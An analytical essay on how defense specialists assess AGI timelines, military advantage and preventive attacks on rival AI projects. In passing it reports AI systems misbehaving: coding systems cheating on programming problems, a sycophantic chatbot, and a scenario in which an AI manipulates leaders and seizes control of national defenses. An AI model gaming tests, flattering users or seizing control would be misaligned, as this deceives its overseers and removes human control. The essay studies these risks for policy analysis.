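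The episode doesn't show that the forecasts caused the neglect. People can worry about two things at once, and several news outlets picked up CNN's story within days. The charge of distraction would be stronger if fear of losing an AI race had led the Pentagon to use chatbots carelessly, and there is some evidence that it did. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to secure "American Military AI Dominance" by removing bureaucratic obstacles and giving about three million military and civilian staff access to advanced AI. CNN's sources said that no single set of standards governed how staff should check the AI's output. But the strategy reflects a general wish to stay ahead of China in military AI, and it would make sense to people who had never heard of superintelligence.

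It is also close to the faster adoption that Horowitz, Kahn and Steckler want. The ship is an example of what can go wrong when adoption moves faster than training and checking.

A chatbot with no plan briefly alarmed American forces about China, much as Agent-5 does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Officials caught the mistake because they checked the underlying intelligence before the boarding began. That check would be worth requiring under either view of AI, though it would work less well against a system that could also influence the intelligence.

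## Analysts who take the danger seriously, and the dispute over preventive attack

Some security writers accept much of what the forecasts say about the danger of AGI, even where they doubt the dates. They want governments to start preparing before anyone can show that AGI is coming, because the preparations may take years. They disagree with the skeptics, and often with one another, about whether a state would attack a rival's AI project to keep the rival from getting AGI first. Aschenbrenner thinks each side would have a strong incentive to attack. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon plans such an attack but never carries it out.

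### Five problems for national security

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five problems that AGI might create for national security. Fearon quotes it in his chapter on nuclear deterrence. AGI might:

- suddenly produce "decisive wonder weapons" that give a large advantage to whoever has them first
- shift the global balance of power
- help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction
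- lead to artificial agents that threaten global security themselves
- make relations between states less stable

Aschenbrenner expects wonder weapons and a shift in power, whereas the race ending of *AI 2027* depends mostly on artificial agents and instability. A planner can accept the list more easily than either forecast because it contains no dates and a government could worry about one item without believing in the others, as Fearon does with biological and chemical weapons.

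### Competition and corner-cutting

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, comes closest to endorsing the forecasts' dates. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people, unless someone makes a serious effort to prevent it. He thinks this would meet almost any reasonable definition of AGI or superintelligence that covers only digital work. He takes no position on robots, so he does not endorse Aschenbrenner's forecast that drones and interceptors will be manufactured rapidly.

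Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Ben Zweibelson, who also takes AGI very seriously, still thought that AI could outperform the smartest people only in narrow and often fragile tasks.

Much of Brundage's warning would still apply after a delay, because it concerns how companies already behave. When he wrote in 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He allows that better procedures explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, he would expect companies to fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and widely available coding systems cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic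 and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

Brundage expects the same pressure that produced a flattering chatbot to affect armed forces as they adopt AI. He describes four possible crises. A small group might use AI to carry out a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack, people might lose control of an advanced system, or a state might attack a rival to stop its AI project. The fourth is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any leader understands it.

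Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who also contributed to the collection, presumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to make decisions, so it is less reassuring about weapons that could respond to each other in seconds. Governments can avoid that danger by refusing to connect such weapons.

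Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with inspections to check that countries follow them. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, which few companies can make, and inspectors could try to account for how each country uses its supply. Brundage calls the computing power they can't account for "dark compute" and wants to reduce it to an acceptable level. A country that broke the rules might lose access to chips, face an embargo or, in an extreme case, face the threat of military action by a coalition.

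He recognizes that this last penalty looks much like the attack he wants to prevent. He says the coalition would be enforcing a known standard, while a preventive attacker acts partly because no standard exists. A country whose data centers were about to be bombed might not care about the distinction, especially if coalition members were running similar projects, but it would at least have known in advance what would provoke the coalition.

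### A call for the military to prepare

Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* gives a vaguer date than Brundage does (within a decade or sooner) but describes a much more extreme change. He thinks the next five years could decide whether humanity survives. He uses "AGI" for a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant area, which other writers call superintelligence. He wants military officers to tell politicians, companies and universities that the danger is unlike that of nuclear or chemical weapons.

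He divides opinion into three camps. "Boomers" expect AI progress to hit a limit, "doomers" expect catastrophe, and "groomers" think that nobody can stop AGI but that careful management could make it enormously beneficial. He is dismissive of the boomers, though he concedes that they may be right and progress may stop permanently short of AGI.

Zweibelson borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of AGI to the step from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs, and adds his own vivid illustration of an intelligence explosion. If an AI could write a competitive doctoral dissertation in a month, 1,000 copies could write 1,000 in the same time, and the results could help improve the next version. He then imagines a million dissertations in a week, a day and finally an hour. But many dissertations, like weapons research, depend on experiments that take much longer than an hour.

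The article opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering. By 2030 the American system has developed defenses that can make incoming weapons harmless. It persuades American leaders that only it can protect them from its Chinese counterpart, and on May 27, 2030 it takes control of the country's defenses. Within 12 hours the Chinese system concludes that it faces a near-certain threat and attacks. The two systems are not allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, which returns humanity to the seventeenth century.

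Zweibelson offers this as an illustration and does not explain how the defenses work. In his story, unlike in *AI 2027*, one side strikes when it fears that the other is about to become too strong. But machines make that decision in hours, and it is much less clear that human leaders would do the same.

### What an attacker would have to believe

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability, and a preemptive attack because it expects the rival to attack first. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, but an attack on an unfinished AI project is normally preventive.

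On ChinaTalk, Schneider asked Horowitz about the theory that if one country were close to AGI, its rival would attack to stop it. Horowitz replied that such an attack would make sense only under three assumptions, and that there are good reasons to doubt all of them.

The attacker would have to believe that AGI will arrive at a distinct moment and give whoever reaches it a sudden jump in capability. Horowitz doubts there will be one such moment, and thinks people may still be arguing 15 years from now about whether AGI exists.

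The attacker would also have to believe that second place was worthless because the winner's AI would immediately cancel out everything the loser had, probably including its nuclear deterrent. A country with even a little doubt about this might prefer to wait and try to catch up. Schneider pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek took only about three months to follow the leading American models, whereas he put the lag for the hydrogen bomb during the Cold War at three years.

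Finally, progress would have to be visible enough for the attacker to know what to hit and when. Horowitz doubts that countries would have such good and timely intelligence about each other's projects.

His doubts about timing are the most convincing. Large data centers are hard to hide, so an attacker would probably know where many of them were but might have no idea how close the researchers inside were to success. His point about the finish line is less convincing, because a government could choose its own line, such as the moment when a rival's AI began to do most of the work of improving itself. Three months is a short delay only if progress is fairly slow, and in the rapid intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes, it might be the whole lead.

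Horowitz says an attacker would need to be "almost absolutely certain" that losing the race meant defeat. How certain it would need to be depends on how much it would lose by attacking. Suppose a leader counts a rival's decisive advantage as a loss of 100 and thinks an attack would prevent this loss only if all three assumptions were true. Suppose also that the leader is equally confident in each assumption and treats them as independent. The table shows how confident the leader would have to be for the attack to look worthwhile. The numbers are invented.

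| Type of attack | Expected cost, including retaliation | Confidence needed in each assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A strike likely to start a nuclear war | 90 | 97% |
| A limited conventional attack | 30 | 67% |
| Sabotage that is hard to trace | 5 | 37% |

Horowitz is right about the first case, a surprise attack on a nuclear power in peacetime with no crisis already under way. He says military history offers almost no precedent for it. His argument does much less to rule out sabotage, although sabotage might also achieve less than the example assumes.

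Attacks on nuclear programs show a similar pattern. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program before its first test but decided against it. Schneider also thought the secret campaign against Iran, which included hacking and assassinations of scientists, was a better guide for AI than open war. Horowitz replied that AI companies, including Chinese ones, were probably already under cyberattack every day. He distinguished hacking to steal secrets from hacking to cause damage, and both from physical action short of war.

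A war over AI might also start in Taiwan. Horowitz worries a lot about a war over the island, but he thinks China is unlikely to start one to seize Taiwan's chip factories, because such a war might kill hundreds of thousands of people and China has other ways to get chips. The Chinese officials in *AI 2027*, however, want to cancel the West's advantage in chips, which China could do without capturing a working factory, so Horowitz's reply only partly answers the scenario.

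### When leaders believe in an imaginary weapon

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks governments and armed forces would then need more than a few years to put it to wide use. But he says the actual date matters less for war and peace than what leaders believe about it. Nuclear deterrence might survive AGI, as Fearon argues, but a frightened government could still attack because it believed it would not. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race decisively.

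Mueller says that AI can lead to war only if leaders have a reason to attack and deterrence fails to stop them. Forecasters tend to concentrate on the reason, although many governments have hated or feared each other and stayed at peace. He therefore asks how a country could persuade a rival not to attack, and sorts the possibilities into three approaches.

A country can make an attack unlikely to succeed by guarding its data centers, hiding them, or spreading the work among several places so that no single loss would be fatal. It might also attack the rival's weapons first, but that could start the war it hoped to avoid. Protection is expensive, and the country has to pay for it in advance. The targets include power lines, chip factories, software and researchers, and an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Protection works particularly badly when a rival has little to lose by attacking,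 because it may try even when the odds are poor.

A country can also threaten to retaliate. The threat would have to go beyond damaging the attacker's AI industry, since a state that was losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own smaller industry to destroy the leader's. Nuclear weapons probably make a threat to retaliate for a large attack believable, but few people would expect a nuclear response to an unexplained fire at a power station. An attacker that expected to remain anonymous would have little reason to fear retaliation of any kind.

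The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards. The United States and China could share some technology or make their projects more open to inspection. More radically, the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure exposed to attack, so that China would not fear what Americans might do with it. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, since private companies own most of the infrastructure and the industry is large enough to absorb many attacks. A winner with overwhelming power could also break its promises, which would cast doubt on Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China's affairs alone.

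A government would probably combine these approaches, but some of them conflict. For example, it cannot give its data centers the best possible protection and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller recommends measures that do little harm to the other goals, such as backup facilities and better ways to identify who carried out a secret attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival feels insecure, though he admits that companies looking for investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

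Chinese leaders might not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that they could let the Americans do the expensive work, steal the results and use them more effectively. Bombing an American laboratory would destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built. None of this would matter if they expected the first AGI to disarm China within weeks, but under most other expectations it gives them alternatives to war.

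### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the worst danger comes before AGI arrives, during a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She worries about the years the forecasts cover, but she rejects their dates for AGI. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years from 2025, although systems with some of its properties may appear sooner.

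Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when those states cannot tell whether a new weapon is for attack or defense. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over places such as Berlin and Cuba while each was unsure what the other could do and would tolerate. She expects AI to bring more of this uncertainty, because it is harder for a government to judge a rival's software or data than to count its missiles.

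She concludes that a fast race could be safer than a slow one, provided that the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress. They could make this possible without publishing their models, by sharing test results and letting others estimate how much computing power and electricity they use. She also thinks AGI could help governments see how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

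This argument depends more on openness than on speed. A fast race in which everyone worked in secret would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also give governments less time to discover their mistakes. In *AI 2027*, even the White House understands what is happening only a few months before superintelligence arrives. Kreps accepts that each side is tempted to keep its work secret, since a country that revealed its projects might fall behind one that did not.

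Openness could also help an attacker. Horowitz regards a shortage of timely information as one of the main obstacles to a preventive attack, and Kreps wants to provide more of it. Whether that would prevent war depends partly on what the information revealed. Evidence that the rival was years from AGI, or that the two countries were level, would calm everyone, but evidence that the rival would succeed next month would give a frightened government a deadline and a list of targets.

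### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to argue against those who want to race for that advantage. They quote Aschenbrenner and Amodei as advocates of the claim. Without trying to prove it, they ask what a well-informed rival would do if it were true.

They argue that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that expected this would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was complete, using hackers, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

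Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this. If the rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, it would not attack, but there would be no race either. The leader could try to keep its project secret, but this would be very hard given the electricity, equipment and people involved. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

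This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on a lead of perhaps two years to allow time for safety work. A lead that long might frighten China into attacking. China could erase much of the lead by stealing American models, but an attack would become more tempting if it couldn't steal them.

The trap is a little easier to escape than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A government might race before its rival was interested because it expected the rival to become so later. A rival might also know that it was behind but not by how much, and keep hoping until it was too late to attack. Aschenbrenner could add that China could accept American terms. But he would then be relying on a nuclear power to misjudge its position or surrender quietly, and he himself accepts that the race could end in a world war.

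Losing control of the AI would defeat the purpose of the race even if no rival attacked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that the sudden leap in capability the leader needs for a decisive advantage would also leave people the least time to find new ways to control the system. The consequences of losing control would also be worse, because the system could by assumption defeat any army in the world. Even a system that stayed under control could let the few people who directed it overthrow their own government.

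Whether cooperation is realistic depends on how much each side would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to one in two. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The illustration assumes these payoffs, so it will not persuade readers who share Aschenbrenner's view that victory by the democracies would be far better than a tie, and his confidence that they could control the AI.

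Each country would also need a way to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much less hopeful about monitoring AI in general. They say inspectors can hardly distinguish civilian from military AI, and that a search thorough enough to do so would expose industrial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to require military systems to carry recognizable markers, such as special hardware. The markers might make weapons easier to count, but they would do little to limit a commercial laboratory about to build superintelligence.

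Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, extend the argument to a world where AI already does much of the work of AI engineering. Their three risks are that a rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack. They say most politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

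That would change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to prevent a change in the balance of power. But the crisis also supports Horowitz. President Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike even though he had photographs of the missiles, far better evidence than anyone is likely to have about a rival's AI.

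Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who think superintelligence is impossible have no reason to attack a rival over it, but also no reason to make sure that their own AI is safe. Persuading them of the danger could therefore lead to better safety rules but also make war more likely. The same writers doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but fear that American talk of a race could lead it to start.

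### An article in the Chinese army's newspaper

American analysts mostly guess at what would convince Chinese leaders to attack an American AI project. A little direct evidence comes from *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

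Rong and Hu think AGI would be much more disruptive than a better version of today's military software, partly because it would speed up science. They expect it to make attack easier than defense, so that the best defense may be to strike first. They conclude that China must urgently learn how to work with AGI and how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The fear that an opponent will use AGI for a surprise attack evidently exists in both China and the United States.

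They also address the hope that better predictions will prevent war. They agree that AGI could reduce miscalculation, much as Kreps argues, but they think it could also make leaders overconfident and encourage desperate gambles. AGI's reasoning would be hard to follow, and nobody has used it in a war, so it might add to the uncertainty it was supposed to reduce. They insist that people must keep control of AI and ask whether a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one.

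Rong and Hu write about striking first on a battlefield where both sides may already have AGI weapons. They do not discuss attacks on an unfinished project, so their article is not a plan to bomb American data centers. They also give no date for AGI. The article appeared on page 7, in a section for military debate, three months before *AI 2027*. The person who translated it into English, partly using AI, found no follow-up to it, and Chinese military writing moved on to practical questions such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

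Chinese government policy suggests different priorities. A plan from August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of AI across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and does not make AGI a goal. According to the translator, most Western specialists conclude that the government is not pursuing AGI as a strategic objective, though at least one, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, admits that he cannot see what the defense sector is doing. The heads of some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but in January 2026 a leader of Alibaba's AI team said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A gap that wide could persuade Chinese leaders to copy American work, sabotage it or concentrate on using the AI they already have, and the article does not indicate which they would choose.

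## Which dates drew the most objection

The two forecasts rest on four assumptions about time, and a critic who calls the timeline too short may be disputing any of them. The first is that AGI arrives around 2027, and the second is that superintelligence follows within about a year. The third is that a lead of months, or at most a few years, is enough for a decisive military advantage. The fourth is that the leader can turn new weapon designs into working units and use them before its rival catches up.

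The table shows which assumptions each writer has rejected, accepted or ignored in published statements. The first ten rows cover people who have served in or advised armed forces, work for a defense research organization or weapons laboratory, or study war and international security. Brundage and Kannegieter come from the technology industry but wrote for the same readers. "Rejects" means a statement conflicts with the assumption, even if the writer mentions neither forecast.

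| Critic | AGI around 2027 | Superintelligence about a year later | A short lead is decisive | New designs soon become fielded forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Ignores, deliberately | Ignores | Rejects, against nuclear powers | Rejects |
| Horowitz | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Scharre | Ignores | Ignores | Rejects | Rejects |
| Steckler | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Rejects |
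| Lindsay | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Ignores |
| Mueller | Rejects | Ignores | Ignores | Rejects |
| Kreps | Rejects | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Generous and colleagues | Ignores | Ignores | Accepts as possible | Rejects, for nuclear forces |
| Mitre and Predd | Ignores | Ignores | Accepts as possible | Ignores |
| Zweibelson | Accepts as possible | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, in a story |
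| Brundage | Accepts, for digital work | Accepts, for digital work | Ignores | Ignores |
| Kannegieter | Rejects | Rejects | Ignores | Ignores |

Six of the ten defense specialists reject the fast fielding of weapons, more than reject any other claim about timing. Four reject the short lead, the other claim closest to their expertise in war and procurement, but just as many reject the arrival date. Only two dispute the quick step from AGI to superintelligence, which seven of the ten never discuss.

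The sample of ten is very small and not random. Fearon, Mueller and Kreps wrote chapters for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and Horowitz, Mitre and Predd edited the series it belongs to. Perry World House, which helped commission the collection, also published Lindsay's essay. So six of the ten rows come from one circle of people who probably know each other's arguments. Steckler set out to study slow adoption, so it is unsurprising that he found some.

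Some of the markings are also judgment calls. Scharre and Lindsay are marked as objecting to the short-lead claim because they doubt that better technology decides wars, but neither discusses how long a lead would have to be. Leaving them out would reduce the objections to that claim to two. Including the defense of nuclear deterrence that Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment gave in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez would add one. Changes this small reverse the order of the arrival-date and short-lead claims, so the only reasonably firm result is that fast fielding drew the most objections.

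Most objections to the short lead are about what a lead could achieve rather than how long it would last. Fearon thinks a nuclear power could still deter a rival that was far ahead, so his objection would apply even if the lead were years instead of months. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, includes the same argument. Horowitz comes closest to objecting to the lead's length when he doubts that finishing second would be worthless.

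The objections to the arrival date also vary widely in size. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. But when *AI 2027* came out, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that some of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s, and that readers might treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Mueller differs from those members by a few years at most. Kreps, who expects AGI between 2040 and 2055, disagrees with the whole team.

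### The Lawfare article

Kannegieter is the only critic in the table who spends a whole article on the technical case against the 2027 date. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, published the article on August 2, 2024, two months after *Situational Awareness*. He had been chief of staff at SparkAI, a machine learning company that John Deere bought in 2023. He then took a similar job at Blue River Technology, and was about to start law school at Yale.

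He barely discusses Aschenbrenner's claims about weapons but worries about their effect. He argues that leaders who think a race will decide their country's survival within three years can justify almost anything, and he compares this with the red scares and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. An extra ten years would make desperate measures unnecessary and allow time for safety research. Even then, AGI would come far sooner than the researchers in one large survey expected. They gave a 50% chance that work such as AI research would be automated by 2060.

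Kannegieter's technical objections begin with Aschenbrenner's baseline. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart high school student, and projected from there to graduate students and beyond. Kannegieter replied that teenagers can drive, do long arithmetic and be trusted not to invent court cases. He argued that putting models and teenagers on one scale was misleading, because models did some things much better and others much worse. His arithmetic example is now out of date, since the leading models have become superhuman at mathematics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His complaint about uneven ability has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that models with excellent test scores still do far less well on the messy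 work inside AI companies.

Kannegieter's central objection was that language models match patterns and cannot reason, so they fail when a problem differs from anything in their training data. He cited several experiments:

- Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" could not work out that B is A.
- GPT-4 never got above 10 percent on arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits.
- Models could write code but failed when someone asked for a simple adjustment based on the same rules.
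- The best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43 percent, while people averaged 84 percent.

The ARC result no longer holds. In December 2024, less than five months after the article appeared, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5 percent, using a very large amount of computing power. In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if that proof is wrong, five-digit arithmetic is no longer a useful guide to what models can do. Philosophers can still argue about whether this is reasoning, but a forecast of dates depends only on whether the systems can do the work.

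He also expected a shortage of data. By one estimate, good public text would run out around 2028. Publishers were suing AI companies over copyright, and machine-written text was filling the internet with errors that later models might learn. He added that much human expertise was never written down. The shortage had not stopped progress by October 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back at four sources of progress that he had expected to keep working through 2028, including training on large bodies of data, and found that all four still were. The lack of written expertise could still slow AI in fields outside AI research.

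Kannegieter overstated the danger of hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Kannegieter thought they would ruin automated research, because a system that sometimes invented a result and then built on it would soon be useless. AI assistants now speed up research at Anthropic, where people remain in control of the work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those people can catch mistakes. Models still hallucinate, as the American military discovered in 2026 when a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship.

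Kannegieter was least successful on "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's term for getting more out of a model by giving it tools or more time to think. He argued that a model without common sense would not know which tool to use or which questions to ask itself. But two of the four sources of progress on Todd's list are longer thinking and software that lets a model take many steps with tools.

Kannegieter's reasons have held up poorly, but his article may still turn out right about 2027 for reasons he did not give. He wrote that overcoming the obstacles would require new tools and more time, and that greater scale alone would not produce AGI in three years. The companies did add new methods, but in November 2026 they still had not announced an AI that could do everything a human expert does.

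### What the evidence of 2026 covers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, changed forecasts more than any other evidence. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's test results, staffing and computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal ability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

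A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, or about 0.7, its contribution alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure, which helped persuade the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier again.

However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might have helped competitors. Kannegieter had urged AI companies in 2024 to publish any secret results that would answer his objections, but two years later outsiders still cannot check much of the strongest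 evidence.

OpenAI published fuller data the same month. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, although its researchers considered AI help very valuable. The difference between the two companies may be real, but Anthropic's gains may also have other causes. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) names more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, as a likely cause.

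Naam instead compares test results with the jobs that employees actually give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, models at Google could manage research tasks that take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after he adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on standard tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times too long.

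A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so it isn't necessarily fatal to the forecast. If the real figure doubled every four months, a pace chosen only for illustration, it would reach the projected level in a little over two years. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecast assumed. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

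Despite these doubts, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier that month. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published on November 19 in the American military trade publication Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Others, including the blogger Zvi, remained more cautious. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 somewhat below half.

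People who rejected an early arrival date should take the possibility seriously, especially since Todd found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Lindsay's estimate of "approximately zero" looks much too confident unless one uses his very strict definition of AGI.

The evidence is weaker on the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Tadepalli argues that METR studied only how far AI has automated AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research will be automated, but think AI will then struggle to collect data in other fields, so METR's result gives them no reason to change their minds. Kannegieter's point about unwritten expertise is similar but applies to an earlier stage.

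None of the new evidence concerns weapons. Fearon says his argument does not depend much on when AGI arrives, so a shorter forecast changes little about it. Some AI researchers do connect AI progress with weapons. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as expecting AI that emerges from a runaway loop to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower humanity. Her prediction depends on how fast anyone can build and field a weapon. Test scores at Anthropic cannot confirm it, and Steckler's findings about drones and factories count against it.

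### Research time and building time

If AI made research 50 times faster, six months would yield 25 years of research, but there would still be only six months to build missiles, test them and train crews.

A weapon might normally need ten years of research followed by three years of building and testing. If the research went 50 times faster, it would take a little over two months, but building and testing would still take three years. That is already quick for a major weapon, since the first Columbia-class submarine is due to take eleven. The whole project would take about 3.2 years instead of 13, making it about four times faster. To field the weapon within six months of starting, building and testing would also have to go about ten times faster.

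Even 25 years is an overestimate, because weapons research needs physical tests. The table shows how much research six months would yield if AI made the thinking 50 times faster but tests took as long as before.

| Share of research time normally spent on physical tests | Research done in six months |
|---|---|
| None | 25 years |
| One tenth | About 4 years |
| One half | About 1 year |

An AI could run many tests in parallel where they did not depend on each other's results, and it could replace some tests with simulations. Still, the gain depends far more on how much testing remains than on whether the AI thinks 50 or 500 times faster.

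The figure of 50 in *AI 2027* describes progress in AI, not arms production. According to Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, a superhuman coder in the scenario makes AI research 5 times faster, and later systems make it 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times faster. By September 2027 the pace is 50 times the current one. The scenario treats weapons production separately and gives its robot factories most of 2028 to expand. A critic can fairly call that expansion too fast, but Kokotajlo and colleagues did not simply apply the research multiplier to factory construction.

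Aschenbrenner expects military technology to advance by a century in less than a decade, a pace at least ten times the usual one. This is much lower than a multiplier of 50, and he relies on robots to do the physical work. If everything sped up tenfold, a weapon that takes three years to build would take about four months.

The reviewer doubts the multipliers even for AI research, because that work also has a slow physical step, which is running experiments on chips. Researchers test an idea on a small model before larger ones, because what works at one size may fail at another. One source told the reviewer that a company might repeat an experiment at 10 or 12 sizes, each taking days or weeks. In March 2027 the scenario has 200,000 automated coders sharing about 5 million advanced chips for experiments, or 25 chips each. The reviewer would rather have a sixth as many coders and a million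 more chips. On this view, superhuman coders would make research between 20 percent and three times faster, well short of the fivefold gain in the scenario.

If that is right, a small lead in AI also grows more slowly. A country two months behind would lack more than eight years of AI progress at 50 times the normal pace, but only six months at three times. The reviewer names the faster pace as one of two assumptions behind the arms race in the story. The other is that a lead in AI gives one country a decisive advantage over all others.

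Slow construction alone does not cancel a lead. If two countries each need three years to build the same weapon and one starts six months earlier, it will have the weapon to itself for six months. To erase that lead, the country behind has to build faster, as Horowitz fears China might, or use the three years to prepare a defense. It has a decent chance of preparing one, because large factories are hard to hide and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. The fielding objection is therefore a better reason to expect any decisive advantage to come later than forecast than to expect none.

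### The other 2027

The year 2027 already had a military meaning in Washington. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, turn 100 that year, and in October 2020 the Communist Party's leaders set a modernization goal for the anniversary. The Defense Department judged in its 2021 report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, that meeting the goal could give Beijing more credible military options against Taiwan. In March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, had told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan could materialize within six years.

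In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi Jinping had instructed his forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. People often shorten this to a prediction that China will invade in 2027, which goes beyond what American intelligence has claimed.

Aschenbrenner uses the coincidence to make his own date more alarming. Nobody seems to have measured how it affects other readers. An official who has spent years planning for 2027 might find a second warning about that year easier to believe, but might also resent a speculative danger that competes for money with missiles and ships the Navy needs now.

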